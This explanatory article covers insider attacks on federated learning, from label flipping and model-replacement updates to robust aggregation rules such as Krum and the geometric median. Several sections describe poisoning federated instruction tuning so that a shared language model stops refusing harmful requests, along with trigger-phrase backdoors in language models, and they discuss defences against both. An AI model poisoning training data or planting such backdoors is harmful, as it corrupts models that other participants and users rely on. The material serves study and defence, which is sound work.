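# Insider attacks in federated learning and what they imply for networks of AI agents

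## Federated learning and what admitting a client establishes

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only its update, which is the resulting change to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). The server combines the updates into a new version of the shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training keyboards and photo apps but is often too private to upload. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists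 Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" detector among the products that use the method, and mentions proposed uses in medical imaging, drug discovery and reinsurance.

The server never receives the clients' data. This protects privacy but prevents the server from inspecting the records behind an update or rerunning the training that produced it. A client that has passed the operator's entry check can therefore send an update that differs greatly from what honest training would produce.

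Suppose ten hospitals want a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. None is allowed to share its patients' images with the others, so they agree to train the model by federated learning, with a university running the server.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In the template that Avent and colleagues give, each round has five steps:

1. The server picks clients from those that meet its eligibility requirements.
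2. The chosen clients download the current weights and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. A hospital shows the model its X-rays in small batches, compares the model's answers with the diagnoses on file, and nudges the weights to reduce the error.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

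The usual formula for combining updates is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced and which most federated learning platforms still offer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, write it in terms of updates, which is the convenient form for thinking about attacks:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$$

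Here $w_t$ is the shared model's weights at the start of round $t$, and $S_t$ is the set of clients in that round. Client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples and finishes its local training with weights $w_{t+1}^{k}$, so $\Delta_k$ is its update. The total number of examples across the clients in the round is $n$. Since the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, the result is a weighted average of the models the clients trained.

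If each of the ten hospitals has 1,000 X-rays, each update counts for a tenth. If nine hospitals' updates would raise a particular model weight by 0.02 and the tenth's would lower it by 0.01, the server raises it by 0.017. The tenth hospital may treat mostly children, have a badly calibrated scanner, or be sabotaging the model, and the server can't tell which from the number alone. The server also never sees the X-rays, so unless somebody audits the hospitals, it has to rely on each one to report its own $n_k$. A hospital that claimed 9,000 X-rays alongside nine others with 1,000 each would have its update count for half of the average.

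The operator chooses how much work clients do in each round. McMahan and colleagues use three settings: $C$, the fraction of clients that take part; $E$, the number of passes each makes over its data; and $B$, the batch size. A client with $n_k$ examples takes $E n_k / B$ training steps per round, so a hospital that makes five passes over 1,000 X-rays in batches of 50 takes 100 steps. At one extreme, every client computes a single step on all of its data, and the average equals one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. Taking more steps locally reduces communication, and in their experiments it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronised gradient descent.

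Averaging separately trained networks can work well if they start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks on different sets of 600 handwritten digits. The averaged network did better on the full training set than either network alone when both had started from the same random weights, but it performed poorly when they had started from different ones. This is why every client downloads the same model at the start of a round. Local training also makes updates harder to check for attacks, because each update results from perhaps a hundred steps on data the server can't see, and the server has no reference value to compare it with.

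### Phones and hospitals

Federated learning has two main forms. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other consumer devices, and Avent and colleagues put their number at up to ten billion. A typical application uses 50 to 5,000 of them per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. Each phone will probably take part only once, and the server keeps no client identifiers. In cross-silo training, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, each with a name and a machine that is nearly always available. The ten hospitals are a cross-silo case, and all ten can take part in every round.

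*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for Android phones. A phone checks in with the server only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server randomly selects a few hundred phones from the perhaps tens of thousands that check in during a given window, and sends them the model and a plan for the computation. It ignores phones that respond too late, and abandons the round if too few respond in time.

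This random draw limits what an attacker can do. If the server picks a tenth of its clients each round, the chance that it picks one particular client five rounds running is one in 100,000. Chen and colleagues also work through a simulation with 100 clients, of which the server draws ten per round. To have a 99% chance of controlling at least four of those ten, an attacker would have to control about 71 of the 100. By contrast, a hospital in a group of ten contributes to every round, receives the new shared model each time, and can adjust its next update in response. As Avent and colleagues point out, a single bad client may therefore be negligible among phones but very damaging among organisations. Yet cross-silo training is also the setting in which the operator knows best who its clients are.

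### Insiders, faults and Byzantine clients

An insider is an admitted client that uses its legitimate access to work against the system's purpose. The person controlling the client need not be its rightful owner. Avent and colleagues define a client-side adversary as someone with full administrative control of the client's machine, whether by right or by breaking in. If an intruder takes over a hospital's training computer, the server receives the same valid credentials and the same false update as it would if the hospital's own management had turned against the project.

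An outsider who controls no client can try to fool the finished model with doctored images, but ordinarily has no access to its weights during training. A dishonest server operator can read every update and alter the model directly. The main worry in that case is usually privacy, and it has led to protocols such as secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. A client can also threaten other clients' privacy without tampering with the model, by following the procedure faithfully while studying the weights it receives for traces of other people's data.

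Insiders are hardest to distinguish from clients that are merely faulty. Avent and colleagues mention low-resolution cameras, users who accidentally tap the wrong label, and bugs in the code that prepares the data, such as one that inverts an image's pixels. If a hospital's X-rays were inverted, an engineer with the data in a data centre would notice by looking at a few of them, but in federated learning nobody outside the hospital can look. Avent and colleagues think such faults are potentially more common than attacks and generally less damaging, which seems right, but an unusual update may come from either.

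Much of the theory deals with this by ignoring motive. A Byzantine client is one that may send anything at all, through fault or malice. The name comes from a computer science allegory about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) sets up the problem in what is now its usual form, where up to $f$ of $n$ clients are Byzantine and the question is what the server can still guarantee. If the server uses plain averaging, it can guarantee nothing even when $f$ is one.

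The Byzantine category is very wide. In the model of *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), a machine that sends no message counts as Byzantine. In cross-device training, 5% or more of the participants in a round may drop out, for example because a phone was unplugged. The $f$ in a theorem is therefore an upper bound on how many machines might fail for any reason, including an attack, and not an estimate of the number of attackers.

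Guarantees of this kind normally assume an honest majority, that is, $f < n/2$. The reason is easy to see with ten hospitals. If five of them coordinate, they can send exactly the updates that five honest hospitals with different patients would send. The server then has two groups of equal size, and nothing in the updates shows which one to believe. Short of half, the guarantees weaken gradually. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) contains a typical bound for Krum, a rule that keeps only the update lying closest to its neighbours. The bound limits how far the server's result can be from the honest average, relative to how much the honest updates differ among themselves (both measured as squared distances). The limiting factor is

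$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

With ten hospitals and one Byzantine client, $\kappa$ is 6.75. With four Byzantine clients it is 18, and with five the denominator is zero, so there is no bound. Because $\kappa$ multiplies the natural spread among the honest hospitals, even the bound for one Byzantine client depends on those hospitals resembling one another.

The honest majority is an assumption about the people and machines behind the clients. The operator may have good grounds for it, but the aggregation rule cannot provide them.

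### What "trusted" can mean

Operators and researchers call clients "trusted" in at least four senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- The client's identity is verified: the updates that arrive under St Mary's name really come from St Mary's.
- The client is eligible: St Mary's is a licensed hospital with enough X-rays and suitable equipment.
- The client carried out the prescribed training: it ran the agreed program on its own records and sent the unaltered result.
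- The contribution is beneficial: the update makes the shared model better at its job.

None of these guarantees the next. A verified and eligible hospital can skip the training and send random numbers. A hospital that runs the program correctly on mislabelled X-rays will send a harmful update without meaning to. One that makes four passes over its data instead of the planned five, without reporting it, has broken the rules, but its update probably still improves the shared model.

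Admitting a client normally establishes its identity and eligibility. Google wants phone owners to take part anonymously, so Bonawitz and colleagues verify the device rather than its owner. They use Android's remote attestation, in which a device gives a remote party evidence that its hardware and software are genuine. The system in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) also requires a genuine device, along with other conditions specific to the task. In *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), an authority signs each sensor's public key, and the sensor then proves that it holds a valid certificate without revealing which sensor it is. This registration happens once per device, before the device contributes anything.

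*Project Florida* (2023) treats malicious and compromised devices as one problem. Its authentication service is meant to protect the system from both by checking a certificate about the device's hardware, software and configuration. This is a reasonable test for a compromised device but a poor one for a malicious device, because a phone in perfect order passes whatever its owner intends to type. Bonawitz and colleagues are more careful about the same kind of check. They claim "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices and acknowledge that they do not address "content farms using uncompromised phones to steer a model".

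Admission is still useful. It keeps out crude impostors, and for known organisations it gives the operator somebody to hold responsible if misconduct is ever discovered. But it happens before the client takes part in training, and the operator cannot see most of what the client does after that.

Evidence about the training itself needs a separate mechanism. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a system named Sentinel so that the server no longer has to "blindly trust" what clients do locally. A protected part of the client's processor records which instructions the training program executes and how it uses key variables such as the gradients and the learning rate. The protected part signs this record together with a fresh number the server issued for the round, so that a client cannot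 reuse an old report. The server discards the update if the record departs from the expected course of training.

If the protected hardware is not compromised, that is real evidence that the client ran the prescribed training. The paper also claims protection against data poisoning, but the mechanism doesn't fully support this claim. Sentinel makes the dataset read-only once the program has loaded it, so it can catch tampering during training but not before the data is loaded. A hospital that changed its diagnoses the evening before training would load the false labels, train on them correctly and pass the check.

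It is harder still to tell whether a contribution is beneficial, because that depends on what the model is for and on what the other clients send. If the server has its own X-rays, it could test each update on them, but an update from the only hospital that sees a rare form of pneumonia could lower accuracy on an ordinary test set and still be the most valuable of the ten.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model. The table lists the four elements that matter most for insiders.

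| Element | Possibilities | Among the ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the model worse in general (an untargeted attack), or plant behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs (a backdoor) | The model misses pneumonia in all kinds of patients, or only on X-rays with a certain mark in the corner |
| Knowledge | The client's own data and the current shared model; sometimes the other clients' updates or the server's aggregation rule | Every hospital receives the shared model; reading the others' updates would take an accomplice or a leak |
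| Number of clients | One, or several acting together; also how often the server selects them | One hospital in every round, or up to four under an honest majority |
| Point of control | The training data, the training procedure, or the submitted update | Falsify diagnoses; change the learning rate or the number of passes; send any numbers at all |

Published attacks differ widely in the knowledge they need. In the *SoK* survey by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a client that reverses the sign of its own update needs no information about other clients, while some more refined attacks require the honest clients' updates from the same round. Chen and colleagues consider that requirement impractical. The attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client before starting its own computation, and might then miss the deadline. This objection is strong when the clients are phones. It is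 weaker when they are ten hospitals with reliable machines and a server that can wait, although the attacker would still need some way to see the other updates.

An attacker who can choose the update a client submits can imitate the effect of any corrupted dataset or altered training procedure, so a defence that withstands arbitrary updates also withstands bad data. Avent and colleagues conjecture that corrupted data cannot achieve everything a falsified update can, but they know of no formal proof. Corrupting data requires less access, however. Falsifying an update requires control of the hospital's training software, whereas a clerk who enters diagnoses can corrupt the data without touching that software. There may also be far more clients whose data an attacker can reach than clients whose software an attacker can replace.

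## Data poisoning: clients that train on corrupted data

Suppose a clerk at one of the ten hospitals changes "pneumonia" to "healthy" on several hundred X-ray records, and the hospital then runs the agreed training program unchanged. This is data poisoning, in which the client trains correctly but on corrupted data. The hospital's update is a genuine result of training, but it pushes the shared model towards missing pneumonia.

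Sentinel's check would miss this, as would any other check that proves only that the training was done correctly. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) therefore proposes that each device also prove that the records in its training set are real sensor readings. The paper claims that this separates poisoned from authentic data without error, even against attackers who adapt. That is plausible for records altered after the sensor produced them, but it doesn't help if somebody points the sensor at a staged scene. It also doesn't cover labels that people add, such as a diagnosis of "healthy" attached to an X-ray, even though the scanner could prove that the X-ray itself is real.

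Attackers also need less care to disguise poisoned data in federated learning. When one organisation collects all the data, someone may inspect it, so some attackers use "clean-label" poisons, whose labels look right to an inspector. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a federated client doesn't need clean-label poisons, because the victim cannot see the client's data.

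### Label flipping

The clerk's attack is an example of label flipping, of which Zhang and colleagues distinguish three versions. The attacker can replace each label with a random one, reverse the numbering of the classes (so that with ten classes, class 2 becomes class 7), or relabel one chosen class as another. The last version suits an attacker who wants the model to make a particular mistake.

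Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) published an early systematic study, *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. They divided the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, evenly and at random among 50 clients. The server selected five clients per round for 200 rounds. In one set of runs, the malicious clients relabelled all their dog images as cats and otherwise trained normally. This attack requires no expertise or knowledge of the model. The main measure was recall, here the share of dog images in a separate test set that the final model recognised as dogs.

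Dog recall fell by about 3 percentage points with two malicious clients among the 50, by 8 points with five, and by 25 with ten. With 20, the model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy only dropped from 78.3% to 74.4% because dogs are one class in ten. An operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily attribute the drop to a mediocre training run.

Neither an attacker nor a defender can identify the pair of classes most vulnerable to the attack just from the model's existing mistakes. The unpoisoned model mistook dogs for cats 200 times in the test set and airplanes for birds only 16 times, yet relabelling airplanes as birds usually did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats.

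### Why averaging limits the damage

A client that follows the training procedure takes its steps with the same learning rate as everybody else, so its update has roughly the ordinary size whatever is in its data. If nine honest hospitals would each raise a certain weight by 0.02 and the tenth, with its labels flipped, would lower it by 0.02, the average still rises by 0.016. The tenth hospital has slowed the learning of this weight by a fifth but has not reversed it. More generally, if a share $m$ of the clients push in exactly the opposite direction, the honest movement shrinks by a factor of $1-2m$ and changes sign only when $m$ exceeds one half. (This limit does not bind a client that enlarges its update before sending it, as in the model replacement attacks covered under backdoors.)

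The formula is too optimistic at high shares of malicious clients, since the model stopped recognising dogs at 40%, not 50%. The random draw is probably part of the reason. If 20 of 50 clients are malicious and the server draws five, malicious clients form a majority in about 31% of rounds. If only five of the 50 are malicious, the figure is about 0.5%. The model also has to rank "dog" above "cat" to label a dog picture correctly, so an attack can cause a wrong answer well before it has reversed everything the honest clients taught.

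Honest clients can also undo the damage later. When Tolpegin and colleagues let malicious clients take part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and ended up about as good as an unpoisoned one. When malicious clients took part only after round 75, recall dropped sharply in rounds with many of them and rose again as soon as the server selected fewer. In these late attacks, final recall for the dog class averaged 57.5% if at least one malicious client took part in the last round and 73.1% if none did.

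This makes label flipping somewhat unreliable for an attacker with a few phones, who can't choose to be in the last round. The attacker can improve the odds by keeping the phones plugged in and online when other people's phones are not. A malicious hospital that takes part in every round doesn't have this problem, because it will always be in the last one.

These experiments favoured the defence because the images were distributed evenly. Every honest client had correctly labelled images of dogs, so most clients' updates counteracted the poison. If the only hospital treating a rare form of pneumonia mislabelled those cases, the other clients' updates would counteract the error much less. In that situation, the share of clients that are malicious matters less than the share of the relevant examples they hold.

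### Weakening a language model's refusals

The same problem arises when clients fine-tune a language model together. In instruction tuning, a developer trains an existing model on instructions paired with good responses, which can include refusals of harmful requests. In the federated version, each client has its own private pairs. To reduce computation, clients usually freeze the large model and train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. A malicious client can fill its dataset with harmful instructions and answers that comply with them, then follow the prescribed training procedure.

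*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to describe this attack. The researchers trained Llama2-7B with ten clients that held 500 examples each, and the server drew three clients per round for 100 rounds. Seven clients trained on logs of real conversations with chatbots. The other three trained on harmful pairs, taken either from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or from another language model prompted to write them. The researchers then gave the finished model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and an automated classifier judged the responses.

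With one set of chat logs and no attack, the classifier judged 66% of the responses safe. This fell to 26% when three malicious clients trained on BeaverTails, and to 11% when they trained on the machine-written data. The score for general helpfulness hardly changed (4.19 without the attack, 4.14 and 4.19 with it), so ordinary use would not have exposed the problem. The attack also worked with more clients. With 100 clients, 30 of them malicious and using machine-written data, the share of safe responses fell from 55% to 9%.

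Three malicious clients out of ten do more damage here than the simple averaging calculation suggests. A likely explanation is that the honest clients' data contains few examples of harmful requests. If 5% of each honest client's 500 examples were refusals of such requests (an assumed figure), the seven honest clients would hold 175 refusals in total. The three malicious clients would hold 1,500 harmful requests with compliant answers. They would therefore make up 30% of the clients but supply about 90% of the examples showing how to respond to harmful requests.

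Ye and colleagues also tried six aggregation rules designed to withstand malicious clients. Krum raised the share of safe responses in the BeaverTails case the most, but only from 26% to 28%. They attribute this to honest and malicious clients both training the model to answer directly and in detail, which makes their updates look alike. When they compared updates from clients with five different datasets, the malicious ones did not form a separate group, and Krum gave no weight to two of the honest clients.

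Their own defence repairs the model after training. The server fine-tunes the finished adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which include harmful requests paired with refusals. When a separate language model wrote the examples, the share of safe responses rose to 84%, higher than without any attack. This approach has the advantage that the server doesn't need to identify the malicious clients, but it does need to know which behaviour to restore. It can write refusals to requests for help building a bomb because people widely agree that a chatbot should refuse them, but it cannot correct a hospital's falsified diagnoses if it doesn't know which ones are false.

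### Can the server recognise the malicious updates?

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on two newer models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and varied the share of malicious clients. The table shows its Llama results for BeaverTails alongside the dog recall from the label-flipping experiment.

| Malicious clients | Dogs recognised (Tolpegin and colleagues) | Harmful requests answered safely (Tao and colleagues) |
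|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 76% |
| 20% | 44% | 21% |
| 30% | 20% | 15% |
| 40% | 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 0% | 8% |

With 20% malicious clients, the image model kept almost two thirds of its ability to recognise dogs, while the language model kept just over a quarter of its safe responses. This pattern fits the explanation about opposing examples, although the experiments differ too much for a strict comparison.

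Contrary to Ye and colleagues, Tao and colleagues find that malicious updates can be told apart. Before the federated training begins, they train a simple classifier, which they call a probe, on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. The probe looks at how local training has changed part of the adapter in the model's first layer. In the version that worked best overall, the server multiplies each client's weight in the average by

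$$w = (1-\rho)^7$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the client's local training steps that the probe flags as malicious. A client with three flagged steps out of ten keeps only 8% of its usual weight before the server rescales the weights to add up to one. With 30% malicious clients, this raised the share of safe responses on the Llama model from 15% to 77%, slightly above the figure without any attack. None of the seven existing defences they tried got beyond 21%.

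The two findings are compatible because the methods use different information. The rules that Ye and colleagues tested flag updates that differ from the rest, without using examples of attacks, while the probe was trained on labelled examples. Those examples were updates from other samples of the same datasets that the clients used in the tests, so the results show that the server can recognise a kind of poisoning that was in the probe's training data. They are weaker evidence that it could recognise new data written to evade the probe.

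A further weakness of the best version is that the probe examines a "shadow" adapter, which each client trains purely for inspection, instead of the adapter that goes into the average. If a client only poisons its data, it will train both adapters on the same bad examples, and the shadow adapter will reveal the poisoning. But a client willing to depart from the procedure could train the shadow adapter on harmless conversations and submit the poisoned one for averaging. Tao and colleagues list other limitations: every client has to start its adapter from the same random seed as the probe's training data, a probe made for one base model may fail on another, and a fixed probe becomes less reliable as the shared model changes. The shadow adapter reduces that last problem but doubled memory use in their measurements.

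### Clients that don't know their data is harmful

Clients can poison the training data without intending to. Private messages contain insults and threats, and a developer's files may contain vulnerable code that she was trying to fix. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "unintended data poisoning" in *FedDetox* and study clients that are unaware of it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, with ten clients, two of which took part in each round. The data contained about 16,000 prompts, 40% of them harmful. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows the model a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt and makes the preferred one more likely.

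Training on the poisoned data raised the model's compliance with AdvBench's harmful prompts from 10.8% to 30.8%. FedDetox puts a small classifier on each client's device to check the prompts before training. If it flags one, the device makes a standard refusal the preferred response and the original answer the rejected one. This reduced compliance to 14.0%. Deleting the flagged examples instead reduced it only to 25.6%, so most of the benefit came from using the harmful prompts to teach refusal. FedDetox only partly restored the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The score was 45.8% after training on clean data, 33.9% after poisoned training and 38.9% with FedDetox.

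Zhu and colleagues made part of the harmful data in this experiment by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in an existing set of pairs, so it was less accidental than the description suggests. The 40% share of harmful data is also probably far more than ordinary correspondence would contain. The experiment shows what happens if unaware clients hold a lot of such data, but it doesn't show that they actually hold that much.

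FedDetox also relies on the client to run the classifier. This is reasonable for clients who would want to know that their data is harmful, but a hostile client can switch the classifier off. FedDetox is therefore not a defence against insider attacks, even if it works well for careless clients.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, report that fine-tuning on only benign examples can weaken the safety behaviour of instruction-tuned models. A drop in how often the shared model refuses requests therefore does not by itself show that somebody attacked it.

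### A few hundred documents

In the attacks described so far, the poisoned share of clients or data has been large, from several percent to half. Much smaller amounts can be enough to plant a backdoor that is set off by a chosen phrase, called the trigger. The clearest evidence is in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

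They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each contained the opening of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

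The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Producing gibberish is a mild harm, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. But the attack's success also depended on the number of poisoned examples when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during the original training survives realistic safety training afterwards. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, continued training on clean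 text slowly weakened the backdoor.

All of these experiments used central training, where a batch containing a poisoned document changes the model directly. In a federation of ten equal clients, the server would divide the effect of one client's poisoned documents by ten before it reached the shared model. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't carry over to federated learning, where the number needed could be much higher and may depend on how the documents are spread across clients and rounds. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, and averaging interrupts that sequence after every round.

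The study undermines the common reassurance that a client with a tiny share of the data can do only a little harm. Honest clients' correctly labeled dog images counteract false dog labels, but ordinary text almost never contains the attacker's trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the backdoor. A hospital that contributed one record in ten thousand to a very large training set might still contribute several hundred poisoned records.

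The poison can also be spread across many clients. As a rough approximation, suppose each poisoned document shifts a client's update by the same small amount $d$. If one of ten clients holds 250 of them, the average moves by $250d/10 = 25d$. If every client holds 25, the average also moves by $25d$, but no single update looks unusual. This could happen if honest clients all drew on the same unverified public dataset. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) tests this kind of spread. With poisoned data distributed across honest clients and making up less than 10% of the training data, the attack success rate exceeded 85%, and the model's ordinary performance remained largely intact. Existing defences against malicious clients were ineffective, which is unsurprising because every client was honest.

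## Why one client can control an average, and the rules that limit it

A client that corrupts only its data still sends the update that training produces. In model poisoning, the client chooses or alters the update itself. Someone who controls the training software at one of the ten hospitals can flip the sign of its update, multiply it by a thousand, or skip the training and make up the numbers. Averaging limits the damage from flipped labels, but not the damage from a client that can make its update any size.

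### One client can choose the result

Blanchard and colleagues proved in a few lines how bad this is. Suppose the server combines the updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ from $n$ clients with fixed weights $\lambda_i$, none of them zero:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i$$

FedAvg is a rule of this kind, with each client's share of the training examples as its weight. Let client $n$ be malicious, and let $U$ be any result it would like the server to reach. It sends

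$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

When the server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other terms, the honest contributions cancel and $F = U$.

Suppose ten hospitals count equally in the average, and nine send 0.02 for a certain model weight. If the tenth wants the average to be −0.5, it sends 10 × (−0.5) − 9 × 0.02 = −5.18. By doing the same for every weight, it can replace the shared model with any other model of the same shape. Giving the tenth hospital less influence doesn't help, because it can send a larger value to compensate. The server would have to exclude it from the average entirely, which requires knowing which hospital to exclude.

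To make the average exactly $U$, the attacker needs to know the other updates, which a hospital normally can't see, but it can get close without them. If the tenth hospital ignored the others and sent −5, the average would be −0.482. If it only wanted to ruin the model, it could send any enormous number.

### Krum

The proof covers every fixed weighted average, so under a robust rule, an update's influence must depend on how it compares with the others. For example, suppose seven clients train a model with a single parameter. Five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.04, and two malicious clients each send 10. The mean of all seven updates is 3.6.

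Blanchard and colleagues point out that two malicious clients can together defeat a rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. In the example, one could send 54.8 and the other 10, which would make the mean of the seven updates exactly 10. The mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the updates, so the server would pick the second attacker's update.

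Krum, their own rule, ignores distant updates when it scores each candidate:

1. For each update, find the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to it, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server wants to withstand.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours.
3. Use the update with the lowest total as the result, and discard the rest.

With $n=7$ and $f=2$, each update has three neighbours. In the original example, where both attackers send 10, the scores are 0.06 for 0.9, 0.02 for each 1.0, 0.03 for 1.1, and 0.09 for 1.2. Each 10 scores about 157 because only one of its neighbours is the other 10, and the other two must be honest updates. Krum selects 1.0, which has the lowest score.

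Blanchard and colleagues require $n > 2f+2$, so that malicious clients can't fill each other's neighbour lists. A malicious update can still be selected, but only if it is close to honest ones. An honest update has $f+1$ non-neighbours. At most $f$ clients are malicious, so at least one of these non-neighbours is honest, and it is at least as far away as every neighbour. Distances between honest updates therefore limit how high an honest update's score can be, and a malicious update has to beat that score.

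The guarantee is that Krum's result, on average, points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, the direction honest training is trying to estimate. It holds only if

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

where $g$ is the true gradient, $d$ is the number of model weights, and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest update from $g$. The factor $\eta$ comes from the proof. For ten hospitals it is about 4.8 with one attacker and 9.1 with three. In the second case the true gradient has to be more than nine times as large as the typical honest error. That may hold early in training, but the gradient shrinks as the model improves. Hospitals can reduce the error by using larger batches, although halving it takes batches four times as large. The proof also assumes that all honest updates come from the same distribution, as if every hospital drew its patients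 from one common pool.

Krum keeps only one update per round, so it wastes most of the honest clients' work. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, and in the example with $m=5$ it returns the honest average, 1.04. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove it robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They also define the best possible value of $\kappa$ for a given rule, where $\kappa$ is the factor in the bound on the rule's distance from the honest average. For ten hospitals and one attacker, their bounds put this value between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum when it averages nine updates. They count one more neighbour in the score than Blanchard and colleagues do, and their results hold for any malicious minority.

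### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values the clients sent for each model weight. The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. In the example, the median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean when the server discards two values from each end.

The trimmed mean works because, if the server trims at least $f$ values from each end, any malicious value that remains must lie between two honest ones. If it had trimmed only one from each end, one of the 10s would have remained and the result would have been 2.86. The server therefore needs an upper limit on the number of attackers to decide how many values to trim, while the median needs no such setting.

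Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy these rules cost. Suppose $n$ clients each hold $s$ examples from the same distribution, and a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of model weights, the error of the trimmed mean is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$$

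and no method can improve on this rate in general. The second term is the ordinary error from having limited data. The first is the price of the attackers. With ten hospitals and 1,000 X-rays each, one attacker adds 0.003 to an ordinary error of 0.010, and four add 0.013. The median has an extra term of $1/s$, which is 0.001 here, but it tolerates more extreme gradients than the trimmed mean does.

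These theorems are harder to apply to neural networks than they look from the formula. The theorem for the median requires several times as many clients as the model has weights, so it doesn't cover ten hospitals training a network of a million weights. One of Yin and colleagues' own experiments didn't meet this requirement either, but both the median and the trimmed mean still worked well. They trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 machines, two of which had reversed labels. With the attack, averaging reached 76.8% accuracy, down from 88.0% without it, while the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

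Small errors in each weight also add up. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the total error of either rule can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. For a million weights, that is 1,000.

### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each update as a single point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The mean minimises the total *squared* distance, so a remote update pulls it strongly. With a single weight, the geometric median equals the median, which is 1.1 in the example.

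A short proof, which *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) adapts from earlier work, shows why it resists attack. Let $D$ be the distance between the geometric median and the honest average, and let $r_i$ be the distance between update $i$ and the honest average. By the triangle inequality, each honest update lies at least $D - r_i$ from the geometric median, and each malicious one at least $r_i - D$. Adding these up over $n-f$ honest and $f$ malicious clients gives a total distance of at least

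$$(n-2f)\,D - \sum_{\text{honest}} r_i + \sum_{\text{malicious}} r_i$$

Since the geometric median has the smallest total distance of any point, this can't exceed the total distance to the honest average, which is the sum of all the $r_i$. The malicious terms cancel, leaving

$$D \le \frac{2(n-f)}{n-2f}\;\bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of $r_i$ over the honest clients. The attackers' distance has disappeared from the result, so sending 10,000 instead of 10 gains them nothing. In the example, the bound puts the geometric median within 0.29 of the honest average, and the actual gap is 0.06. With several weights it can land outside the region that the honest updates span, as *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) shows, but it can't go far.

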